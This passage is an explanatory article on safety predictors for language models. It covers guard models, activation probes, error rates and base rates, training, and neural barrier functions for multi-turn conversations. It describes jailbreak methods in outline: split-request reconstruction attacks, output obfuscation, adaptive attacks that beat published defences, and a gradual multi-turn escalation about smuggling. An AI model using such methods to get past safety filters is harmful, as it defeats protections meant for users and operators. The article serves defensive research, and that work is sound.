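# Learned safety predictors and neural barrier functions for screening harmful queries to language models

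## What is a learned safety predictor, and how are its errors counted?

A learned safety predictor is a neural network that scores how likely a query to a language model, or the conversation so far, is to lead to a harmful answer. Developers already train language models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, but this training is not reliable. People keep finding jailbreaks, inputs or series of inputs written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. A predictor adds a check that does not depend on the model's own refusals.

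The score usually lies between 0 and 1. Many predictors compute it from an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that two differently worded requests for the same thing get similar vectors. The operator sets a threshold. If a query scores at or above it, the system blocks the query or escalates it to a slower, more careful check. The choice of threshold is separate from calibration, which concerns whether a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of harm.

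A single-turn conversation has one query and one answer. In a multi-turn conversation, a harmful purpose may emerge only over several messages that each look innocent alone, so some predictors score the whole conversation so far. A neural barrier function is a predictor of this kind, based on control theory and meant to keep the conversation inside a safe region.

### Where the predictor can stand

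A predictor can check a query at several points, the earliest of which is before the query reaches the language model. Systems often use a guard model at this point, which is a separate language model or text classifier trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The user waits while the guard model runs, so speed matters. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard model with 0.3 billion parameters that labels a short text in 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 milliseconds for a guard model with 8 billion parameters on the same hardware.

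If the query goes through, the language model processes it by computing activations, the internal numbers from which it produces its answer. A probe is a small classifier that reads those activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. They estimate that running it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge each query. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, and a probe trained on one model's activations can't simply be reused on another model.

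A classifier can also check the model's answer before the user sees it. An exchange classifier evaluates the user's input and the model's output together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic that starts with the query and keeps scoring while the model writes, so the system can stop an answer partway.

When a filter blocks a harmful query before it reaches the model, the model generates no harmful text, so there is nothing to withhold. The operator can put the same filter in front of many models without changing them or having access to their weights. But the filter screens queries without the model's answer, so it may block queries the model would have answered harmlessly and pass queries that lead to harmful answers.

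One error is blocking a harmless question that contains alarming words. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no judgment a developer specifies. Jev gave the question "What is suicide?" a harm score of 0.59, enough for a block at a threshold of 0.5. It gave the language model's answer to that question a score of 0.03.

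A predictor that reads only the query can also miss harm that the query does not show. Cunningham and colleagues' red-teamers (people a developer asks to break its system) got past input filters with reconstruction attacks, which split a harmful request into pieces within the input. Reading only the output is not enough either, because output obfuscation attacks produce answers that look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced their separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input and used about 50% more computation.

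They then reduced the computation by combining positions. In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, while the whole system would have refused 0.05%. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some extra computation, but the user notices nothing unless the larger classifier also flags the exchange.

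### Counting the errors

A predictor can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, so every query falls into one of four cells. The counts in the table are for a hypothetical day with 1,000,000 queries, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Predictor flags the query | Predictor lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful query** | true positive (TP): 900 | false negative (FN), a miss: 100 |
| **Benign query** | false positive (FP), a false alarm: 4,995 | true negative (TN): 994,005 |

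The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful queries that the predictor does not flag. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, defines it as FN / (TP + FN), here 100 / 1,000, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign queries that the predictor flags, FP / (FP + TN), here 4,995 / 999,000, or 0.5%. Neither rate depends on how common harmful queries are, because each is calculated over only harmful or only benign queries.

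Both rates describe the predictor alone, but a user deals with the whole system. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign queries that the system declines to answer, including those refused by the language model itself. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals for which the system gives a harmful answer. A harmful query that the predictor misses does not always get a harmful answer, because the language model may still refuse it.

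In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment, the filter's error rates differed from those of the whole system. They placed the filter, Jev, in front of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 labelled benign. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev flagged 698 of the harmful prompts and missed 22, a miss rate of 3.1%. The language model did not answer 5 of those 22, so it answered 17 harmful prompts (2.4%), compared with 527 (73.2%) without the filter. Jev also flagged 24 of the benign prompts (9.6%), and the language model refused three more, bringing the system's total to 27 refusals (10.8%).

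Even the 2.4% is not quite an attack success rate, because the prompts were plain requests from public test sets and "answered" meant only that an automatic check found no refusal in the text. One author read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model and judged six safe. The 9.6% does not predict what ordinary users would experience either, since the benign prompts came from XSTest, a test set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The choice of benign queries matters a great deal. For example, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of legitimate questions about computer security.

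### Why most flags can be wrong

In the invented day of traffic the predictor catches 90% of harmful queries and wrongly flags one benign query in 200. It raises 5,895 flags in all, and only 900 of them, about 15%, are correct. The cause is the base rate, the share of harmful queries in the traffic. If *r* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then Bayes' theorem gives

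share of flags that are correct = *r*(1 − *m*) / [*r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*].

This share is also called precision. When *r* is one in a thousand, the benign term has a weight of 0.999 and the harmful term 0.001, so precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Eliminating misses would raise precision only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value, with the miss rate still at 10%, would raise it to 64%.

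Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 belonged to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore a detector that did much worse.

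The severity of the problem for language models depends on the base rate of harmful queries, which nobody knows well. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents, assumes that 8% of queries are malicious, based on earlier studies of chat traffic. At that rate, a detector with false-positive and false-negative rates of 10% would be right in 44% of its flags. For a filter aimed at a narrow and serious kind of harm, the share of harmful queries is probably far smaller. The Anthropic system, which targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of traffic, so it caught at most one harmful query per 2,000 queries, even if every flag was correct. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper counts all refused queries. The figure is therefore a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate and doesn't measure how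 many harmful queries the system missed.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold reduces misses, but it also flags more benign queries, because some of them score as high as some harmful ones. The next table keeps the same million queries and adds invented error rates for a lower and a higher threshold. F1 is a common summary score that combines precision with the share of harmful queries caught, and it equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

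| Threshold | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Harmful queries let through | Benign queries flagged | Flags that are correct | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 5% | 2% | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% | 98.00% | 0.09 |
| Middle | 10% | 0.5% | 100 | 4,995 | 15.3% | 99.49% | 0.26 |
| Higher | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 999 | 41.2% | 99.87% | 0.52 |

The effect of raising the threshold depends on whether a high score indicates danger or safety. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for instance, a low score indicates danger, so raising the threshold produces more false alarms.

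Real scores show the same trade-off between the two errors, though its size depends on the test set. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that Jev gave an average score of 0.98 to harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of blunt requests, and 0.87 to the harmful prompts in XSTest, which are closer in wording to benign ones. Raising the threshold let through few AdvBench prompts but many more from XSTest. They also tried a compromise that blocked prompts scoring 0.9 or above, passed those scoring below 0.3, and had Jev check the answers to the rest. Recorded refusals of benign prompts fell from 27 to 10, but answers to harmful prompts rose from 17 to 40.

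Deciding which error should count more requires judging how much harm each one does. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold with a formula that weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. They reasoned that attacks are rare and that ordinary users should almost never be blocked.

### What accuracy and F1 leave out

Accuracy is the share of all queries that the predictor labels correctly. It rises down the table even as the miss rate climbs from 5% to 30%. A predictor that flagged nothing would be more accurate than all three in the table, with an accuracy of 99.9% and a miss rate of 100%. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this problem in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. The models they tested for predicting dangerous actions by AI agents could be fairly accurate while missing a substantial part of the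 risky cases, because most of the recorded actions were safe.

F1 ignores true negatives, so it avoids that distortion, but it has two others. First, it changes with the mix of the test set. The middle row scores 0.26 on the invented traffic, but with the same error rates it would score 0.94 on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign queries. Second, F1 combines both error rates into one score. On that balanced set, a predictor with a miss rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of about 10.5% would also score 0.94, although it lets through a tenth as many harmful queries as the middle row.

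Published results often include only F1, from which a reader cannot work out the miss rate. For example, Zaratiana and colleagues report an average F1 of 87.7 (out of 100) over five sets of prompts at a fixed threshold of 0.5. An average can also hide large changes on individual test sets. When they added rules that made the guard model more likely to classify a prompt as unsafe, F1 rose by 3.5 points on one test set and fell by 6.1 on another, a drop they attribute to extra false alarms, while the average changed by only 0.3.

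The better practice is to report the miss rate with either the false-positive rate or the precision at a stated base rate. *PreAct-Bench* reports precision at a base rate of 8%. At that rate, every flag GPT-5.4 raised was correct, but it missed 31% of the cases that ended badly. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but only about a third of its flags were correct.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A miss rate also depends on whether the attacker adapted the harmful queries to the predictor. A static attack is prepared without regard to the predictor under test, and is often a prompt from a published collection. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the prompts in response to the predictor. The success of an adaptive attack depends partly on how much of the model the attacker can see. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who know a model's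 internals, those who see its output scores, and those who see only its final output. They attacked 12 published defences adaptively and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The gap is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studies a related problem, hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads for a user. On one small model, the success rate of the strongest attack, averaged over the defences, was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

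However, an attack that a paper calls "adaptive" may not be adaptive by the definition above. For Kramár and colleagues' "Adaptive Red Teaming" test set, another language model rewrote each harmful request once, with no feedback from the probe, so the attack is static. Their selected probe still missed 42% of these requests, compared with 2.4% of those altered with published jailbreaks. An adaptive attacker can always use a static attack that works, so the adaptive miss rate is at least as high as the worst static one.

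## How is a network trained to judge a single query?

To train a safety predictor, developers write a policy defining what counts as harmful, collect prompts, label each one by that policy, and adjust a network until its scores agree with the labels. Then they test it on prompts they kept out of training. They don't give the network a rule for recognising harm, so its judgments depend on the labelled examples and on whatever it learned from general text beforehand.

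### From a written policy to labelled prompts

The policy divides harm into categories and defines the limits of each. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a family of guard models whose policy has nine categories for prompts, including violence, self-harm, personal information and copyright. It also has three levels of severity, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". The middle level is for content that some applications would allow and others would not. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, has a much more detailed policy, with 2,940 subcategories. Its developers also use the policy to generate the training prompts, a method they take from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

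People can't label a million prompts by hand, so language models label most of them. The Qwen Team collected more than 1.19 million prompts and responses, some written by people and some by language models. Several Qwen models then voted on labels for the samples that had none. On a small set that people had also labelled, the votes reached an F1 above 0.9, which is good but still leaves errors in the training data.

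The benign examples need as much care as the harmful ones. If every training prompt that mentions explosives is harmful, the network can do well by learning the vocabulary alone. The Qwen Team therefore wrote pairs of harmful and benign prompts with the same sentence structure, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. HaloGuard's developers also kept the topic and the alarming words the same, changing only the intent, and wrote such a benign counterpart for every harmful subcategory.

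They also found that a network can easily learn the wrong cue. In an early version of their data, only the harmful prompts were translated, and the resulting guard was almost certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe. It had learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. Translating the benign prompts as well reduced the problem, but the released models still flag too many benign prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages.

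The mix of safe and unsafe training examples affects how strict the model is. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples, the model moved some borderline prompts from unsafe to safe. The team used this effect to train a stricter and a looser model on half of the data. They then had both models label the other half and marked the cases where the two disagreed as controversial.

### From text to a score

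The network splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a vector. Its layers then combine information across tokens, so that "shoot" gets a different vector in a sentence about a film than in a threat. The result is the prompt's embedding, whose numbers serve as features *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ. Developers usually build this part by adapting a language model already trained on a large amount of text, rather than training one from scratch.

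An output layer turns the features into one number, the logit *z*. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant called the bias:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The logit can be any number, so a sigmoid function squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of features, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the weights are (2, −1), the bias is −0.5 and a prompt has the features (0.9, 0.2). Then

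*z* = 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, and *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)) ≈ 0.75.

Training needs a measure of how bad that score is, given the label. The usual one is cross-entropy loss. With *y* = 1 for a harmful prompt and *y* = 0 for a benign one,

*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

For a score of 0.75, the loss is −ln 0.75 ≈ 0.29 if the label is harmful and −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39 if it is benign. The loss is much larger for confident mistakes, such as 4.6 for a score of 0.99 on a benign prompt.

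The training program then changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. For this loss the size of the correction depends on *p* − *y*, the gap between score and label, and each weight changes by

Δ*w*ᵢ = −*η*(*p* − *y*)*x*ᵢ,

where *η* is a small step size. With *η* = 0.1, one step raises the example's score from 0.750 to 0.759 if the label is harmful and lowers it to 0.723 if the label is benign. The second correction is about three times as large, because the score was further from the label. This is also why wrong labels do damage. When the network is right about a prompt and the label is wrong, the training program makes a large correction in the wrong direction.

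In a full network the same correction passes back through the layers and changes how they compute the embedding. The program repeats this for batches of prompts, usually going through the whole data set several times. Training HaloGuard's smaller model took three passes through 1.2 million prompts, which ran for eight hours on two H100 graphics processors.

Many predictors choose among several labels. If exactly one label applies, a softmax function converts the logits to probabilities that add up to 1,

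*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ),

and the loss is −ln *p* for the correct label. If several can apply at once, as when a prompt involves both fraud and a privacy violation, each label gets its own sigmoid and the program adds up the losses.

### The held-out test

A network can memorise its training data, so developers measure its errors on prompts it has not seen. Translations, paraphrases and paired examples make it harder to keep the training and test sets separate. If a harmful prompt is in the training set and its benign counterpart is in the test set, the network may recognise the topic without having learned to distinguish the two intents. HaloGuard's developers therefore assign a prompt, its counterpart and every variant of either to the same set.

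Researchers compare predictors on published collections of labelled prompts, such as ToxicChat, which contains conversational messages, and WildGuardTest, which mixes harmful and benign prompts. These prompts are fixed, so high scores on them are not evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks.

### Guard models that write a verdict

Most open guard models are language models that read a prompt, often with the policy in front of it, and write a verdict such as "unsafe" followed by a category. Meta's Llama Guard introduced this design in 2023. In 2024 Google followed with ShieldGemma, and the researchers behind WildGuard added training on adversarial prompts and a check for whether a response is a refusal. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss, applied to each token of the correct verdict in turn:

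*L* = −Σₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | the prompt and the earlier tokens of the verdict).

Generating the verdict as text makes direct use of what the language model has learned, but it takes time because each token needs another pass through the network. In tests by Zaratiana and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma took 85 milliseconds to judge a short text because it generates only a yes or a no. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard generates a longer verdict and took five times as long.

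The older guards vary widely in performance, and larger ones are not always better. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares them on seven English prompt sets. ShieldGemma-27B has an average F1 of 70.0 (out of 100), while WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, has 85.8. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scores 75.9, below the 79.4 of its smaller predecessor, Llama Guard 3. *RealGuard* (2026) reports the share of harmful requests caught, which is more informative. Llama Guard 3 and 4 each caught just under 64%, even though Llama Guard 3 was 86.5% accurate on the same task.

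Qwen3Guard's largest model has a reported average F1 of 90.0, but this average uses the better of two modes' scores on each test set. The strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe, while the loose mode counts them as safe. With the same mode used on every test set, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose). An operator has to choose a mode before knowing the correct labels, so the lower figures are closer to what the operator would get.

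HaloGuard 1.0 has the highest averages in these comparisons, 90.9 with 0.8 billion parameters and 92.1 with 4 billion. The best older guard, PolyGuard-Qwen, averages 87.0. The smaller HaloGuard missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of benign ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives two conflicting pairs of error rates for the larger model, 7.7% missed and 4.7% flagged in one place, and 9.6% missed and 3.5% flagged in another, so it's unclear whether the larger model misses fewer harmful prompts.

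The lead warrants some caution because the developers ran the evaluation themselves. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which covers their later guard for responses, repeats the prompt scores without a new test. The training data also include material from benchmarks, used as models of style and as difficult benign examples, which may raise the guard's scores on tests written in a similar way. The scores for older guards in the HaloGuard and GLiGuard papers match the Qwen Team's to the decimal, so they probably come from the same runs and do not independently confirm one another.

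### Compact classifiers

A predictor doesn't need to generate text, so it can be built from an encoder, a network that turns a whole text into vectors in a single pass. Zaratiana and colleagues built GLiGuard this way. Its input is a list of possible labels followed by the text to check. Each token's vector can use information from every other token, so by the last layer the vector for the label "unsafe" reflects the text being checked. A small network then computes a logit from each label's vector.

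One pass therefore classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe, assigns any of 14 harm categories, and identifies the type of jailbreak if there is one. The training prompts came from WildGuardTrain, the dataset published with WildGuard, and GPT-4.1 labeled their harm categories and jailbreak types. During training, the labels were shuffled and some were randomly left out so that the model would not rely on their order or on a complete list. Operators can choose which labels to include, but Zaratiana and colleagues leave broader tests with other sets of labels to future work.

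GLiGuard averages an F1 of 87.7 on five prompt sets, compared with 88.0 for WildGuard, which has 23 times as many parameters. Most of a large guard's size therefore seems unnecessary for sorting fixed prompts. GLiGuard's speed advantage also holds in batches of four, where it handled 133 texts a second and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard handled 8.2.

### Classifiers on the model's own activations

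Most probes take their features from a single layer of the language model. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) proposes HERALD, which follows a prompt through every layer.

For each layer, HERALD needs a direction that separates harmful prompts from safe ones. Mohammad and Bayazıt record the activations at the last token of each training prompt and compute the average for harmful prompts, *μ*(harm), and for safe prompts, *μ*(safe). The direction is

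*v* ∝ *S*⁻¹ (*μ*(harm) − *μ*(safe)),

where *S* measures how much the activations vary among prompts with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to features that vary for other reasons, such as length or style. For a new prompt, HERALD computes the cosine between its activations and this direction at every layer. The values for harmful prompts start near zero and climb to about 0.4 or more, while those for benign prompts stay near zero on average.

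Seven numbers summarise the curve, including its final value, how steadily it rises and the layer at which it first crosses a set level. A network with 288 parameters turns these numbers into a score. For a typical model with 32 layers, the stored directions take up 262 kilobytes, and the extra computation is a few millionths of the computation needed to process the prompt.

HERALD's average F1 on eight prompt sets ranges from 84.7 to 89.3, depending on the language model. Following the curve across layers improves the score slightly compared with using only the last layer's value. On OLMo2-7B, which has the best result, it raises the average from 87.8 to 89.3. The gain is somewhat larger on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, where the score rises from 96.3 to 98.4. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute this to jailbreaks revealing their intent gradually. Their own measurements don't fit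 this explanation well, since jailbreaks cross the threshold earlier than any other kind of harmful prompt, at about layer 7 in Llama-3.1-8B.

In the reported results, HERALD beats every guard model on WildJailbreak only when it uses OLMo2-7B, though the paper states that it does so whichever language model it uses. With the other three models, HERALD scores between 92.1 and 95.8, below the best guard's 96.9. WildJailbreak also shares source material with HERALD's training data. On 412 prompts chosen to differ from that data, HERALD's lead over the best guard with OLMo2-7B shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9.

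HERALD's false alarm rate averaged 1.1% to 1.4% across seven benign test sets. The programming and school mathematics problems lower this average, because HERALD flagged none of them. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1%.

Mohammad and Bayazıt also removed the harm direction from one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's refusal rate on jailbreak prompts fell from 94.5% to 61.0%. This suggests that the probe and the model's own refusals depend partly on the same internal signal, so a prompt whose harmful purpose the model fails to detect may also get past the probe.

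A probe also has to wait for the model to process the prompt. Das and Fioretto (2026) measured the effect on latency in *NEUROFILTER*, using a 32-billion-parameter model. On ordinary turns, their probe added 0.06 milliseconds and Llama Guard 4 added 379. But stopping a request took longer with the probe (632 milliseconds) than with Llama Guard 4 (549), because the large model had to run first.

The next table gives average F1 on the five prompt sets that Zaratiana and colleagues used. The HaloGuard averages are recalculated from its published scores on those five sets. HERALD's average covers eight sets, so it is only roughly comparable.

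| Predictor | What it reads | Size (parameters) | Average F1 | Lowest F1 on one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | text | 27 billion | 69.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | text | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.6 |
| WildGuard | text | 7 billion | 88.0 | 72.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | text | 7 billion | 89.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | text | 8 billion | 88.7 | 68.8 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | text | 0.8 billion | 93.2 | 83.7 |
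| HaloGuard 1.0 | text | 4 billion | 94.4 | 87.4 |
| GLiGuard | text | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 69.0 |
| HERALD on OLMo2-7B | the model's activations | 288, plus one direction per layer | 89.3 | 73.1 |

### Disputed labels

Seven of the nine predictors in the table score lowest on the OpenAI Moderation test set, partly because test sets follow different policies. OpenAI Moderation treats many borderline prompts as safe, while Aegis treats them as unsafe. When Qwen3Guard's largest model switches from strict to loose mode, its F1 rises from 68.8 to 81.3 on OpenAI Moderation but falls from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis. No single setting can agree with both, so a predictor's average score over test sets partly reflects how well its policy matches theirs.

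Some labels are hard to defend under any policy. Zaratiana and colleagues examined a sample of GLiGuard's errors and found that a substantial share came from ambiguous or doubtful labels. One test set labels a request for the driver's licence number of Frodo Baggins, a character in *The Lord of the Rings*, as unsafe. Another prompt, which asks for help finding a hit man, is labelled safe. In the OpenAI Moderation set, all the supposed misses they examined were prompts in which people described their own injuries or past self-harm without asking for anything dangerous.

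To try to measure the effect, HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guard disagreed with a test label, and judged the label wrong in 51.5% of them. They considered 77% of the labels wrong among supposed misses, including a "harmful" label on a request for a joke about men, but only 3% wrong among supposed false alarms. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

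The true figure may well be below 9.5%, but 3.1% is probably too low. The developers judged the labels by the same policy that had generated the guard's training data, so the guard and the reviewers would tend to agree. They also reviewed only prompts where the guard and the label disagreed, so they never rechecked harmful prompts that were labelled "safe" and that the guard passed.

### Prompts that are harmful only in context

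Other errors arise because the text doesn't contain enough information. Aegis 2.0 includes fragments of longer conversations, such as "Yes, that is the one" and "Are you doing well today?", with the label "unsafe". Annotators had seen the whole conversation, but GLiGuard gets only the fragment, so better training on single prompts can't fix these errors.

With little context, the network relies on individual words. GLiGuard flagged "Like a gun?" as violence and "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation, though both are labeled "safe". Its genuine misses were often harmful requests inside long pieces of fiction or role-play. Zaratiana and colleagues suggest that the surrounding story dilutes the signs of harm.

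### Predictors that do not transfer

A predictor can also fail because the prompts it screens differ from its training prompts. The compact classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reaches an F1 of 87.5 on Aegis 2.0 when trained on that dataset, and 82.1 when trained on WildGuardMix. The drop can be larger for HERALD. On Llama-3.1-8B, its F1 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, is 97.6 when trained on WildGuardMix but 84.9 when trained on Aegis.

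Das and Fioretto found a more serious failure when the kind of harm changed. They studied assistants with access to personal records, where the same disclosure can be right or wrong depending on who asks. An insurance agent may need a customer's policy details but should not get information meant for that customer's doctor. The request may contain nothing that looks dangerous.

One study trained a general harmfulness probe on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and 2,000 benign ones, then tested it on requests for private information in an insurance setting. The probe's accuracy did not exceed 65% at any layer of the model, GPT-OSS 20B, and was close to chance at several layers. In the study's single-prompt tests, Llama Guard 4 caught every improper request but also flagged 76% of the proper ones, even with the privacy rules in its instructions.

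Probes trained on the insurance setting itself were close to 100% accurate at most layers, so the activations did contain the relevant information. However, that figure probably overstates how well the probes would handle new requests, because the same prompt could appear in both training and test data with a different profile. Das and Fioretto combined 80 prompts with 200 personal profiles to make 16,000 examples, and made sure only that no identical combination appeared in both sets.

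The model also represented different kinds of privacy violation differently. The directions for the insurance setting and for a scheduling assistant were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of zero, so a probe for one would be of little use for the other. Probes trained on Qwen 2.5 7B also lost accuracy at most layers when Das and Fioretto applied them to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They recommend retraining the probes after every fine-tuning, which takes little computation once labelled examples for the setting exist.

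## How does a neural barrier function judge a query within a conversation?

A query that is harmless by itself can be unsafe after certain earlier turns. A predictor that reads one query at a time can't detect this, because it gives the same text the same score in every conversation. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who claims to work for a fireworks company. When the user asks outright about making fireworks and bombs, the language model refuses. In another conversation, the user starts with questions about the job, asks how the process differs from making a bomb, and then requests "their production processes", and the model answers. The last message contains no alarming word, and only the message before it shows that "their" includes bombs.

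Besides clarifying what a query refers to, earlier turns can give the user answers to build on, so each request has to go only slightly further than the last answer. The language model also computes each answer from the whole conversation, and Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *THRD* that partial compliance in early turns makes further compliance more likely. In over 70% of the attacks they analysed, their detector first raised an alarm at the second turn or later.

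*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines accumulated risk as present when a conversation as a whole breaks the policy, every turn scores below the threshold when judged alone, and a score that also uses the earlier turns crosses its threshold. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) also argues for reading the conversation history, and cites MHJ, a collection of 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. Skilled attackers use the flow of a conversation in ways that automated single-prompt attacks do not reproduce.

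### The conversation as a system with a state

Hu and colleagues take their approach from control theory, the study of how to keep systems such as cars and robots behaving as intended. A control engineer describes a system by its state, the numbers that matter for what it does next, such as a car's position and speed. Inputs like steering change the state. The engineer defines a set of safe states and looks for inputs that keep the system inside it, a property called forward invariance. A control barrier function is a function of the state. Its sign shows whether a state is in the safe set, and it rules out inputs that would take the system out of that set.

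In a conversation, the state is a vector that summarises the turns so far, and the input is the user's next query. The analogy with a car is imperfect because a car's controller chooses the steering, whereas here the user, who may be the attacker, chooses the input and the defender can only veto it.

At turn *k*, an existing sentence-embedding model converts the user's query into a vector *u*ₖ and the language model's response into a vector *z*ₖ, each with 768 numbers. Two small networks, *f* and *g*, then model the conversation:

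*x*ₖ = *f*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *u*ₖ)

*z*ₖ = *g*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ)

The first equation updates the state *x* from its previous value and the new query, starting from a vector of zeros. The second predicts the embedding of the response. Training the networks to make this prediction forces the state to carry information about what the language model has probably said, though the filter doesn't use the prediction.

The first equation does not include the language model's actual response. The state depends only on the user's queries and on what *f* learned about typical responses, so it is the same whether the model answered the previous question in full or refused it. The same filter can therefore be used with different models, but it does not account for what the model in use has revealed.

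### From the state to a decision

The safety predictor *h* is a third network, with only about 50,000 weights. It takes the previous state and the new query and computes probabilities for five labels, of which 1 to 4 count as safe and 5 as unsafe. Its output is a difference between two of these probabilities:

*h*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *u*ₖ) = *p*(unsafe label) − *p*(likeliest safe label)

Suppose the four safe labels get probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the unsafe label gets 0.40. Then *h* = 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10. A positive value blocks the query, even though the safe labels add up to 0.60, which makes a harmful answer less likely than not. If the whole 0.60 fell on one safe label, *h* would be 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and the query would pass. The sign of *h* depends only on whether the unsafe label is the most likely of the five, which can happen at any probability above 0.20.

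The neural barrier function *φ* applies this predictor to everything the user might ask next:

*φ*ₖ(*x*) = max *h*(*x*, *û*) + *η*

The maximum is taken over all queries *û* that could plausibly come at turn *k*, and *η* is a nonnegative margin. The safe set contains the states for which *φ* is negative. So *h* scores a particular query, whereas *φ* scores the conversation before that query arrives. Suppose three queries could follow, with *h* values of −0.40, −0.05 and +0.02. With *η* = 0, the barrier is +0.02, so the conversation is already outside the safe set, even if the user then asks the first query, which is the safest of the three.

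Nobody can compute this maximum for a real conversation, because nobody has a list of every plausible query. During training, Hu and colleagues assume that the attack queries in their data are the worst ones available at each turn. The running filter drops the maximum altogether. It computes *h* for the query that the user has sent and blocks the query if

*h*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *u*ₖ) + *η* ≥ 0.

The proven safety certificate applies to the version with the maximum and depends on assumptions that the filter does not check while running. An operator would install a safety predictor that also takes a summary of the earlier queries as input.

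In one of the published sample conversations, an attack on GPT-3.5 without the filter, the user asks about the history of smuggling, then about Prohibition, then about modern methods, and finally for a worked example. The four queries score −0.561, −0.0002, +0.0008 and +0.0016, and only the last one got an answer rated as harmful. With *η* = 0, the filter would block the third query, one turn before the harmful answer. With *η* = 0.001, the margin used for the main results, it would already block the second, which a history student might well ask. Many scores in the published samples lie within 0.002 of zero, so even a margin of 0.001 can change many decisions.

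### The four training losses

The training program minimises a weighted sum of four losses. The dynamics loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual embedding of each response, added up over the turns:

*L*(dyn) = Σₖ ‖*z*ₖ − *g*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ)‖²

The second is the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label, computed from both the previous state and the query.

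The safe-set loss concerns the sign of *h*:

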